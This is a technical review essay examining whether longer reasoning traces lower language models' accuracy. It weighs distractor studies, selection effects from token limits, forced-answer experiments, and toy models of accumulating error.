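| Zebra puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini mostly rise; the rest are flat or noisy | All nine fall |

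Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on four standard sets of arithmetic word problems in the three models tested, even though one of the sets includes irrelevant numbers. However, the traces were shorter than 1,000 tokens, so the models may not have reasoned long enough for accuracy to start falling. Accuracy also mostly stayed flat or rose on tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

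The models in that study are now well over a year old. Newer ones generally gain from more reasoning, although tests of them mostly use effort settings and tasks very different from that study's. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that going from no reasoning to low effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 20.6 points, and that medium and high effort made it nearly perfect on all but the longest problems. But more reasoning does little for some tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a visual test that is much easier for people, Claude Fable 5 did no better when it spent 31 times as much per question.

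Declines still occur, but they tend to be small or irregular. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested whether models understand expressions whose meaning depends on the situation. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest setting, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini 3 models each dipped at one step up in effort. On the reverse-engineering challenges in *Reveree* (2026), an Opus model scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra-high. These scores match 15, 14 and 13 challenges solved out of 29, so each drop may be a single challenge.

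An average can also hide losses on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) ran eight models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and each failed some tasks at its highest effort that it had solved at its lowest. These reversals may just be luck, since the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

### The same questions with and without distractors

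Comparing different tasks leaves it unclear why accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, kept the questions the same and changed the text around them. They presented each question from eleven existing benchmarks alone, with random documents, with random chat history, or with a "hard negative", a text that resembles useful material but doesn't help. Then they ranked five answers to each question by length, as in the natural setup.

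Without distractors, accuracy rose with reasoning length on Musique, where the model must combine facts from several documents, and on a customer-service task from TauBench. It fell on a test of social bias and on a set of hard logic problems. With hard negatives added as distractors, accuracy fell with length for every model tested and on every benchmark, including the two where it had risen.

Hard negatives also make the input longer, and most of them exceed 12,000 tokens, but length doesn't seem to be the main reason they lower accuracy. Distractors more similar to the question led to longer traces and lower accuracy, whereas longer distractors did not lead to longer traces. Mixing several types of distractor also lowered accuracy more than any single type, even with the total length held constant. Random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score across the benchmarks from 77.8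 to 70.8. Context dilution predicts some drop from unrelated text, but the misleading text in hard negatives lowered the score much further, to 48.0.

Lee and colleagues also trained models with a reward for picking out the useful information in their reasoning. The share of distracted traces fell, and accuracy rose more than with a reward for correct answers alone. We would expect this if distracted traces cause mistakes, but training also changes how a model processes the question before it writes anything.

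In *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), the distractors were instructions embedded in a reference text. Reasoning seemed to make some models more likely to follow them, but the effect differed between models.

### Directed errors and scattered ones

The content account predicts directed errors, and the grade predictions are the best evidence for them because Gema and colleagues measured the drift towards sleep and stress across hundreds of students. The answer of 26 in the counting task is just as clearly directed, but it comes from one trace chosen as an illustration. Counting how many of all the wrong answers matched a number or calculation from the distractors would provide stronger evidence.

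Lee and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on the same counting task and found that it directed much more attention to the distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This result links the mistakes to the distractors, but not specifically to what the model wrote about them, since the distractors are already in the question.

Evidence from ordinary benchmarks points the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models each question at least 30 times and split their error into two parts:

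error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. For each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one study compared the longer half of the answers with the shorter half. Accuracy was similar, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half. By contrast, requesting a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy and slightly reduced that share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

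Variance in this sense can include directed errors, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that longer reasoning makes errors more scattered. Suppose a model answers the counting question ten times, giving 2 seven times and 26 three times. Its most common answer is correct, so the mistakes count mainly as variance, even though all three follow the same distractor. GPQA also contains no planted distractors to pull answers in a particular direction. The results of Hägele and colleagues are therefore a reason not to assume that long reasoning usually fails in a directed way, but they don't contradict the findings on grades.

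Self-doubt is weaker evidence for the content account. In the zebra puzzles, the evidence for it comes from reading selected traces, and the wrong answers don't point to any particular feature. Two other studies counted signs of self-doubt. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, 221 of 312 traces longer than 8,000 tokens contained an explicit reconsideration, such as "wait" or "I made a mistake", and those traces were 12% less accurate than the rest. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 traces on competition mathematics and found more unproductive self-reflection in those with wrong answers, even among traces of similar length.

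The second result makes length alone an unlikely explanation, but a model may express doubt because it is already failing. Cases where doubt led a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one would be stronger evidence that doubt causes errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites cases in which a model had the correct answer and then changed it, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) sets out a method for tracking what happens after the correct answer first appears. But a model can also lose a correct answer through a random error, as in noise accumulation, or because misleading material led it to a different answer.

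### Whether the trace only reports a drift

Even a directed error doesn't prove that the written words caused it. In the board game question, the 13% in the prompt might gain influence over the network's hidden states (its internal states at each position) as positions accumulate, whatever the model writes. The trace would then mention 13 × 2 because the hidden states had already drifted towards it, and writing it down would not have contributed to the error. If so, directed errors are compatible with the computation account.

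This objection has some support. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that hidden states often contain a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the text. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers can suppress excessive deliberation by adjusting the hidden states directly. But hidden states produce every token a model writes, so they necessarily shape the trace. The objection also requires that the tokens, once written, have no effect on the answer.

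The natural setup suggests a way to test that. All five samples for a question start from the same prompt, so their hidden states are identical, apart from tiny rounding differences, until their tokens differ. If the hidden states drift towards 26 in one sample but not in another, the difference must have started with the tokens. This doesn't yet refute the objection, because the number of tokens might be all that matters, or the reasoning in every sample might leave the model with the same probabilities, say 70% for 2 and 30% for 26, so that chance determines the final answer.

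To rule out both possibilities, researchers could take finished traces of equal length and sample the answer many times from each. If one trace almost always led to the answer 2 and another to 26, the difference would come from the choice of tokens. This test would still not detect a drift that occurs in every trace, which could lower average accuracy as the budget grows.

A second approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the hidden states, and compare its predictions at each point in the reasoning with what the text has revealed so far. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) make such comparisons. If the probe could predict 26 long before the trace mentioned it, that would support the objection. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe predicted the model's decision hardly better than the text alone for the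 first three quarters of the reasoning, and became almost perfect only at the end. By then it may simply have been detecting information copied from the trace.

Probes can also mislead when a model is about to name a candidate answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested them just before a model first named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. A probe that detects "26" may therefore be detecting only the next word, not a decision. The pattern reversed when they tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, using other questions and a different type of probe, so they don't treat the first result as general. In their view, only an intervention that has passed its own checks can establish whether a model has made a decision.

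Some evidence also suggests that a reasoning trace doesn't always reflect what the model's hidden states contain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers copied hidden states from a reasoning trace into another run of the model. The copied states could yield the correct answer even when the original trace had ended in a wrong one.

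The most decisive test would be to edit the board game trace, replacing the passage that multiplies 13 by 2 with an equally long one that counts the two games. If the trace only reflects a drift without causing it, the model should still tend to answer 26.

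## Whether length causes the decline or harder cases run longer

Accuracy can fall with reasoning length even if further reasoning never changes an answer. Suppose a model is working on four problems, and we interrupt it to ask for its current answers. Three are correct, so its accuracy is 75%. The model then finishes two of the problems it had right and keeps reasoning about the other two. It has one of those right and one wrong, so its accuracy on the unfinished problems is 50%. A graph of accuracy against length would fall by 25 points, although no answer changed.

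Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, use this example to illustrate the selection effect.

### Splitting a decline into two parts

Let M(T) be the accuracy among traces still running after T tokens. For a later point T′, Zhou and colleagues split the change in accuracy like this:

M(T′) − M(T) = [B(T′) − B(T)] + [B(T) − M(T)]

Here B is the accuracy of the traces still running at T′. The first bracket compares these same traces at two points, so it measures how further reasoning changed their accuracy. The second bracket measures the change in accuracy that comes from a change in which traces remain. In the example, the two surviving traces have an accuracy of 50% at both points, so the first bracket is 0 and the second is 50 − 75 = −25.

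To measure both parts, the researchers needed answers from a model that hadn't finished reasoning. Every 512 tokens, they copied the trace so far, closed the reasoning in the copy and prompted the model for an answer, while the original trace continued. These forced answers are somewhat artificial. When the researchers closed the reasoning without prompting for an answer, the model gave one only 31% of the time, although those answers mostly matched the forced ones in whether they solved the problem.

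The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from its larger model, R1. It attempted 262 of the harder competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Changes are from the previous row, in percentage points.

| Tokens | Traces still running | Accuracy among them | Change within traces | Change in which traces remain |
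|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 197 | 50.8% | | |
| 2,560 | 166 | 51.8% | +7.2 | −6.2 |
| 3,072 | 146 | 51.4% | +2.7 | −3.2 |
| 3,584 | 125 | 53.6% | +8.0 | −5.8 |
| 4,096 | 97 | 46.4% | +2.1 | −9.3 |

Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among traces still running fell by 4.4 points. Changes within traces added 20.0 points, while changes in which traces remained subtracted 24.4. Accuracy therefore fell even though answers within traces improved on balance. The 20.0 points are a sum over four intervals, each with fewer traces than the last, so no single group necessarily improved by that much.

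Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in all eleven combinations they tested, which covered six models, two sets of problems, several levels of numerical precision and one longer budget. The change within traces was always positive, though with a limit of 16,384 tokens the uncertainty range included zero. In that run, accuracy among traces still running fell by 28.6 points, and the change in which traces remained contributed −36.5 points.

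A second analysis suggests that problem difficulty explains only a small part of the decline. The researchers sorted whole traces by their final length, and accuracy fell by 8.6 points for every 512 tokens in the 7B model. Comparing only problems with the same official difficulty level removed about 3% of this decline. Excluding traces that hit the token limit removed most of it, and the remaining slope of 1.1 points was compatible with zero. The longest group consisted largely of traces that ran out of tokens before the model settled on an answer. Official levels are a crude guide to what a particular model finds hard, so difficulty may matter more than 3% suggests. Still, setting a token limit and then sorting traces by length will produce a decline from the unfinished traces alone.

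Zhou and colleagues conclude that the declines in the literature come largely from which traces remain at longer lengths. That is plausible for curves that group answers to different problems by length. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), for instance, reports that DeepSeek R1's accuracy on MATH-500 was 93.3% at moderate lengths and 44.4% in the longest tenth of its answers, and it treats an unusually long trace as a sign that the model is struggling.

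But the conclusion doesn't extend to curves that score every problem at every budget, because the set of problems stays the same. *When More Thinking Hurts* reports such a curve. The experimenters cut the reasoning off at a fixed budget and appended "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early. On 60 competition problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 scored 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and 54.9% with 16,000. These figures deserve little weight, however. If the model gives one deterministic answer to each problem, as the paper describes, its accuracy can only change in steps of 1.7 points, so it could not have fallen by 0.9. The paper's counts of lost answers are also inconsistent. It lists 31 losses from 1,000 tokens onwards but 79 from 12,000 onwards, although the first count should include the second.

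### How often further reasoning loses a correct answer

Further reasoning can raise accuracy on average while still turning some correct answers into wrong ones. Whether the model should stop depends on how likely its current answer is to be correct compared with its final answer. Two traces might each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, while the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Continuing hurts the first and helps the second, so the chance of a correct final answer isn't enough to determine whether further reasoning does harm.

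Zhou and colleagues estimated how further reasoning after a correct answer affects accuracy in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They found 379 problems on which the model had a correct answer at some checkpoint within the first 2,048 tokens, and took the first such checkpoint in each trace, regardless of how the trace ended. They then had the model continue four times from each checkpoint. The continuations ended with a correct answer 96.4% of the time, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average.

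A few problems accounted for most of the losses. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, and two or more lost it at only 13. From 12 of the points, the original trace had gone on to a wrong answer. New continuations from those 12 kept the correct answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% elsewhere. So some traces were much more likely than others to lose the correct answer.

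Every point tested started with a correct answer, so continuing could only do harm, and the 3.6-point figure doesn't measure the overall effect of reasoning for longer. In a separate run of 2,936 traces, the same model lost an early correct answer in 100 cases, but in 249 it had no correct answer in the first 2,048 tokens and then ended with one. Some of the lost answers may also have been lucky, because when the researchers sampled 16 immediate answers at each of the 12 fragile points, only 80% were correct.

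Two other studies report much larger losses. *Thinking Past the Answer* forced an answer after every line of reasoning and compared the model's final accuracy with its score if it had stopped at its first correct answer. On GPQA, Qwen3 scored 55.8% normally and 77.9% with this ideal stopping. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the figures were 58.3% and 91.7%, so on a third of the problems the model reached a correct answer but ended with a wrong one.

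This design compares a trace with its own earlier stages, so the gap can't come from harder questions or from some attempts being more confused than others. Its weakness is that it uses the answer key to choose the stopping point, so a lucky guess partway through can count as a correct answer that the model later lost. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed independently at ten points would pick the right one at least once 94% of the time, although only 25% of its final answers would be right. Qwen3 averaged about 125 lines per GPQA question, but its successive answers are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller, though it could still be considerable.

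The researchers reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but models lost correct answers more often on free-form ones (24% of the cases they had solved at some point, against 11% for multiple-choice). This counts against pure guessing, though the two kinds of question probably differ in more than their format. Blind luck is implausible on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, but a model comparing several candidates may give the right one when interrupted without having settled on it. The size of the effect may also depend on the number of interruptions. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the benefit of ideal stopping, with at most eight checkpoints per trace, and got gains of only 1.8 and 2.5 points for their two main models, though on easier problems.

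The lost answers look more like mistakes in reasoning than slips in arithmetic. A second model classified 4,842 of them, all from tests with images, and attributed most to faulty logic or misreading the image. In one case, a model had the correct count of 6, then wrote that two bricks were missing on the right side and answered 5.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the role of luck by sampling 16 answers at each stopping point instead of one, a method they call step-wise truncation probing. Six models produced 16 traces for each of 963 questions, and the researchers cut each trace about every 256 tokens. On average, accuracy at the end of a trace was 9.03 points below its peak earlier in the trace. The gap was 16.98 points on GPQA and 1.83 on MATH-500.

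Picking the highest of many noisy measurements still exaggerates the fall. If the model had exactly a 50% chance of being right at each of 20 stopping points in a trace, and 16 answers were sampled at each point, the best point would score about 73% on average. The trace would then appear to lose 23 points although nothing had changed. The exaggeration is largest when the model is unsure and vanishes when it is always right or always wrong, which may partly explain why the gap is much bigger on GPQA than on MATH-500. When Guan and colleagues used only four answers per point instead of 16, the average fall was 11.07 points instead of 9.03, so it would probably shrink further with more than 16.

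Their data also contain a better measure of the effect of length. They calculated what would happen if all 16 traces for a question stopped at the same token limit, instead of each stopping at its own best point. The result for each limit is then based on 256 answers, so luck affects it much less. With the best limit for each question, accuracy reached about 76%, compared with 72.3% for complete traces. Even this gain of about four points is somewhat too high, because the limits were still chosen after seeing the results.

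### Short and long answers to the same question

Another way to rule out differences between questions is to compare many answers to the same question. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, drew 20 answers per question from four models and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

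| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The largest gap, 34.5 points, can't come from token limits, because Hassid and colleagues left out traces that were unfinished at 32,768 tokens. The gap also doesn't mean that hard questions need little reasoning, since R1-670B used about 13,000 tokens on the easiest third of the questions and 28,400 on the hardest. Within the hardest third, its correct answers averaged 23,000 tokens and its wrong ones 31,700. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports a similar difference for two smaller models distilled from R1, whose wrong answers were on average more than 5,500 tokens longer than their correct answers to the same problem.

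The design holds the question fixed but doesn't control what happens during each attempt. Confusion during an attempt could make it both longer and wrong, as it could in the natural setup of Gema and colleagues.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model gets confused on 20% of its attempts. Confused attempts always run longer than the others and are right 30% of the time, while the rest are right 90% of the time. If we draw five answers to each question, the shortest is right about 90% of the time and the longest about 50%. If we draw twenty, the longest is right only about 31% of the time. Length has no effect on accuracy in this example. The gap between shortest and longest grows from 40 to 59 points because a larger sample is more likely to include a confused attempt.

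Several findings are consistent with this. Hassid and colleagues found that wrong traces contained more words such as "wait" and "alternatively". This usually held among traces of similar length, so the wrong traces differed in more than their number of tokens. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that most measures of a model's uncertainty are already higher early in traces that end wrongly, before much extra length accumulates. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy depended on relative length mainly for questions that a model solved on some attempts but not others. On those questions, both unusually short and unusually long answers were less accurate.

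This evidence doesn't prove that confusion is the whole explanation, because length could also reduce accuracy on its own. Matching traces by length doesn't settle the matter either. *U-Space* (2026) points out that the comparison is still observational, because the model determined how long each trace is.

*Value Leakage* (2026) found that most models showed less bias on estimation questions when they reasoned for longer. But the models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on what the paper calls the "bad" side of a threshold. The first estimate may therefore have led to both the longer reasoning and the lower bias, and the researchers warn against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias. The same caution applies when longer reasoning goes with worse answers.

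Hassid and colleagues also controlled length themselves, though in training. They trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions, giving each copy the shortest, the longest or a randomly chosen trace out of ten for every question. The copy trained on the shortest traces scored 57.9% on the mathematics competitions, compared with 56.0% for the longest and 56.3% for the random ones. These differences are much smaller than those in the table, and the copy trained on the shortest traces may have learned better habits as well as brevity.

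### Budgets that researchers assign

Confusion is a serious problem for Gema and colleagues' natural setup, which ranks five answers to each question by length. It is much less of a problem when they compare average accuracy under different requested budgets, because they assign the budget before the model starts. A model that gets confused on 20% of its attempts for reasons unrelated to the budget does so equally often at 1,024 tokens and at 16,384. In the made-up example, accuracy would be 78% at both. If confusion becomes more common at larger budgets, the larger budgets caused the increase.

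Medical researchers use the same logic when they compare patients by the dose a trial assigned instead of the dose they took. Sicker patients may skip doses, just as models may write more on harder questions, but neither affects the original assignment. Difficulty can again bias the comparison if someone sorts the answers given under a single budget by how many tokens the model used.

Assigning a budget also makes the effect of length harder to isolate, because the model can read how much reasoning the experimenter wants, even in the cautioned setup. A medical trial can avoid this problem by giving everyone pills that look the same. Inserting "Wait" to force a model to continue leaves the prompt unchanged but adds text to the trace that could lead the model to reconsider its answer.

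Forced answers at fixed points in a trace avoid both problems, because the prompt stays the same and the experimenter adds nothing to the reasoning that continues. Zhou and colleagues used them only on mathematics, with models of up to eight billion parameters, and there is reason to doubt that their results carry over to tasks with distractors. On MATH-500, the 7B model had a correct answer only 25.6% of the time after 512 tokens, so further reasoning could still raise its accuracy substantially. In the counting task, Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly before any reasoning, so further reasoning could lower its accuracy but hardly raise it. The counting question also contains material that can lead the model to a wrong answer, which an ordinary mathematics problem doesn't.

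### Which declines remain

Declines found only by ranking answers by length are poor evidence that length lowers accuracy. They include the fall on zebra puzzles and DeepSeek R1's drop on counting questions with five distractors, neither of which appeared in the controlled setup. Lee and colleagues showed that distractors lower accuracy, but they too ranked the answers by length, so confusion could explain why the longer answers were less accurate.

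On mathematics, further reasoning does turn some correct answers into wrong ones. By the best estimates, this lowers accuracy by a few points, and in the small models that Zhou and colleagues followed, it was outweighed by wrong answers that later became correct.

The strongest remaining evidence that length causes the decline comes from tests with assigned reasoning budgets. Some models gave worse answers when asked to reason longer on counting with distractors, trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes, and predicting grades without examples. A tendency for harder cases to run longer can't explain these declines, but the wording of the request may have contributed, so they can't yet be attributed to length alone.

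## Models in which errors accumulate with each step

Even when longer reasoning does lower accuracy, the cause may be noise that accumulates with each step rather than misleading material. A simple formula for the chance of error can also explain why accuracy rises at first, since dividing a problem into smaller steps makes each step easier.

### A toy model

Suppose a problem requires a fixed amount of work W, which a model divides equally among N steps. Each step fails with probability

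e + c(W/N)²

Here e is the risk of a slip, such as miscopying a number, which every step carries however small it is. The second term is the risk that comes from the step's difficulty, and it grows with the square of the step's share of the work. If steps fail independently and a single failure ruins the answer, accuracy is about

exp(−(eN + cW²/N))

More steps increase the total risk of slips, eN, and reduce the total risk from difficulty, cW²/N. Accuracy is highest where the two are equal, at N = W√(c/e). With W = 20, c = 0.01 and e = 0.0025, that is 40 steps:

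| Steps | Total risk of slips | Total risk from difficulty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 160 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.65 |

If the problem is twice as large, the best number of steps doubles to 80 and the best accuracy drops to 0.67. For a more capable model, with c a quarter as large, 20 steps are best and accuracy reaches 0.90.

The curve depends on both terms. Without slips, more steps would always help. If the risk from difficulty grew only in proportion to a step's share of the work, that risk would total cW for any number of steps. Splitting the problem would then not help, and slips would make accuracy fall from the start.

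### Splitting a sum into steps

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, analyse a similar model for a problem with T additions. Each of the N steps consists of a sub-question, such as "2 + 1 =", and its answer. Accuracy is

A(N) = α[(1 − E)(1 − σ)]ᴺ

where σ is the chance of writing the wrong sub-question, E is the chance of answering it wrongly and α is a constant. In the simplest version, σ = T/C and E = T/(NM). M is the model's capability, roughly the number of additions it can do in one step, and C is the hardest problem its training prepares it for. Smaller steps reduce E but not σ, which therefore plays the part of the slips in the toy model.

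When T is much smaller than C, the best number of steps is approximately √(CT/2)/M. This number therefore grows with the difficulty of the problem and shrinks as the model becomes more capable.

These results assume that the chance of answering a sub-question correctly doesn't depend on the earlier steps, and that the chance of writing the wrong sub-question doesn't depend on the size of the step. Wu and colleagues justify the second assumption with measurements from their own models. Between the smallest and largest steps, the training error on sub-questions differed by a factor of about three, while the error on their answers differed by a factor of about 10,000. The formula also has no separate term for checking or backtracking, so mistakes are never repaired and accuracy approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

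The simplest version also sets an unrealistically low limit on accuracy. With α = 1, accuracy cannot exceed exp(−T/M), so a model with M = 20 would solve at most 37% of problems with 20 additions. Wu and colleagues show that the main conclusions hold for a broader class of error functions. The error model is more useful for explaining the shape of the curve than for predicting particular scores.

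To test the theory, the experimenters trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with five to nine layers. The problems had 12 to 80 additions, and a special token after each question set the number of additions per step. As the number of steps increased, accuracy rose and then fell. It peaked at more steps for harder problems and at fewer steps for models with more layers. On problems with 24 additions, one model scored 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. A selection effect can't explain this fall, because the experimenters set the number of steps before the model began. When they trained this model further with rewards for correct answers, it came to use five steps most often.

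The evidence from larger models is weaker. On hard competition problems, accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and at 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter version. Wu and colleagues varied the examples in the prompt to get solutions of different lengths, but the models still determined each solution's length, and the short and long solutions covered different sets of questions. Longer solutions may therefore be less accurate partly because more of them are confused attempts.

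### Steps after the answer

In the addition experiments, a longer trace splits the same work into smaller steps. Reasoning models, by contrast, often continue after they have found the answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* reports that several models could solve many of the problems that prompted long traces even when they wrote little or no reasoning. Extra steps on such problems can't make the work much easier, but they can still introduce or correct mistakes.

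Suppose that each extra step turns a correct answer into a wrong one with probability 0.0025 and a wrong answer into a correct one with probability 0.01. Accuracy then moves towards 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 80%, wherever it starts. The same error rates can therefore lower accuracy on an easy task where the model starts at 95% and raise it on a hard one where it starts at 60%. This could partly explain why Claude Opus 4 got worse at counting two objects with further reasoning, while small models got better at competition mathematics.

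### Other sources of risk

The risk per step may also grow as the trace gets longer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the chance of error at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

where ε₀ is the initial risk and γ/L is the increase per step. They tested models on puzzles that require a sequence of moves to turn one arrangement of items into another. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. An initial risk of 2% that increases by 0.1 points with each move gives 77%, 34% and, at 50 moves, 10%.

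The fit is good, but the puzzles with more moves are also harder, so the fall doesn't show that longer reasoning lowers accuracy on the same puzzle. When Guo and colleagues encouraged models to reason longer, accuracy rose by 0.8 points. They attribute the growing risk to attention spreading out, but the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the increase their formula requires. The rest would have to come from a loss of attention to key tokens, which they didn't measure separately.

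In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) predict that whether longer reasoning helps depends on the number of options at each step. They treat a step as a choice among m options and argue that the error at that step grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is the effective number of dimensions in the model's representation of the problem.

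If d = 2, the total error is proportional to the number of steps times the number of options per step. Choosing among 4,096 answers in a single step gives 4,096 units of error, while choosing in four steps with eight options each gives 4 × 8 = 32. Stretching the four steps to eight creates several routes to each answer. In the theory, this is equivalent to having about 2.8 options per step, so the error falls to about 23. But if the same problem naturally consists of twelve yes-or-no choices, the error is 12 × 2 = 24, and stretching it to 24 steps raises the error to about 34.

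The threshold is exp(d/2) options, or about 2.7 in this example. Above it, accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, while below it accuracy falls from the start. Nadgir and colleagues found this pattern in a two-layer transformer trained on artificial problems. They also tested two larger models on mathematics, and error was often lowest at intermediate lengths, but they acknowledge these results don't definitively prove a best length exists.

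### Answers that spread out

*Does Thinking More always Help?* attributes the inverted U in accuracy to variation in a model's answers rather than to the failure of individual steps. Whenever a model tried to stop reasoning, the experimenters added "Wait" to make it continue. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 rose from 82.2% with 385 tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with about 16,000.

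The paper's theory represents the model's possible answers as a bell curve, and the reward for an answer as another bell curve centred on the correct one. If δ is the distance between the two centres and v is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

exp(−δ²/2v) / √(2πv)

which is highest when v = δ². When the model's typical answer is far from the correct one, a wider spread at first puts more answers near the correct one. Beyond v = δ², it mostly scatters them elsewhere. When the typical answer is already correct, any widening lowers the reward. The paper suggests that longer reasoning widens the spread, and that the early gains in accuracy are therefore largely an illusion.

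This plausibly explains the fall in accuracy but not the rise. The model already answered 82% of the questions correctly, and spreading out its answers would usually lower accuracy on those. On the rest, random variation would seldom produce the correct number, because a word problem requires an exact answer. The paper's remedy, which divides the tokens among several independent traces and takes the most common answer, also supports this conclusion. It raised accuracy on GSM8K by 10.1% compared with ordinary reasoning. Voting helps when the correct answer is already the most common one, and in those cases, under the theory, more spread should lower accuracy from the start.

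The experimenters measured the spread with entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 3.0 while accuracy fell from 83.2% to 78.3%. These figures are hard to reconcile if entropy reflects only different answers, because even in bits, an entropy of 3.0 would require the wrong answers to be spread over more than 1,000 values per question. The measure may therefore also reflect differences in wording.

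The experimenters sampled several answers after the same trace, so the spread they measured doesn't come from differences between traces. It might arise because the trace contains several candidate answers, or because any sequence of that length is harder for the model to use. Only the first explanation depends on the content of the tokens, and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

### Errors in the text and in the hidden states

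Accumulating noise can lower accuracy even without misleading material. Whether this supports the computation account depends on how an error passes from one step to the next.

Suppose a model is calculating 2 + 1 + 3 + 4 and writes "2 + 1 = 4". It reads the 4 back in, adds 3 to get 7, then adds 4 and answers 11 instead of 10. The last two additions are correct, so the error reached the answer through the content of the trace. Writing "2 + 1 = 3" would have used the same number of tokens and led to the right answer.

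Wu and colleagues model errors of this kind, since their formula multiplies the chances of writing each sub-question and each answer correctly. Their model explains how an inverted U can arise without distractors, but it describes reasoning in which the written values matter. Someone who believes that reasoning tokens only add computation therefore can't use it to explain the decline.

To explain falling accuracy by accumulating errors, someone who holds that reasoning tokens only add computation must assume that noise builds up in the hidden states no matter which tokens the model writes. An ordinary transformer gives noise little opportunity to build up this way, because a hidden error can't return to the first layer without changing a written token. The analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also covers latent reasoning models, which feed the final hidden state back into the first layer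 instead of writing a token. If those states aren't readable as text, the number of sequential hidden operations can grow with the length of the reasoning, which gives hidden errors more opportunities to build up.

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compare the two kinds of model. Many slightly different hidden states lead to the same written token, so writing "3" discards small disturbances, whereas a latent model passes them on. If each step multiplies the existing error by a factor F and adds new noise, the expected squared error after M steps, relative to that of a single step, is

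(1 − F²ᴹ)/(1 − F²)

With F = 1.1, this sum is about 27 after 10 steps and 211 after 20. With F = 0.9, it never exceeds 5.3, so hidden noise doesn't necessarily grow without limit. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) uses a similar series to derive a maximum useful length for ordinary reasoning. But the series represents an error as a quantity that grows smoothly, whereas a written step can also remove a small error completely.

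A latent model called Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K, while a model that wrote out its steps scored 42.9%, although Coconut did better on a task that required exploring several paths. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) tested the effect of noise directly by adding it to the hidden states of a small Llama model. Accuracy on GSM8K held up better when the model wrote some tokens than when all its reasoning was latent.

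However, writing a token removes only the hidden noise that would otherwise have passed through that token. Zou and colleagues describe each written step as a fresh start, but later positions can still attend to the hidden states of earlier ones, including any noise in them.

Rounding errors are an example of hidden noise that can affect an ordinary reasoning model. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models while varying the number and type of graphics processors and the batch size. The models always chose the most probable token, so exact arithmetic would have produced the same text every time.

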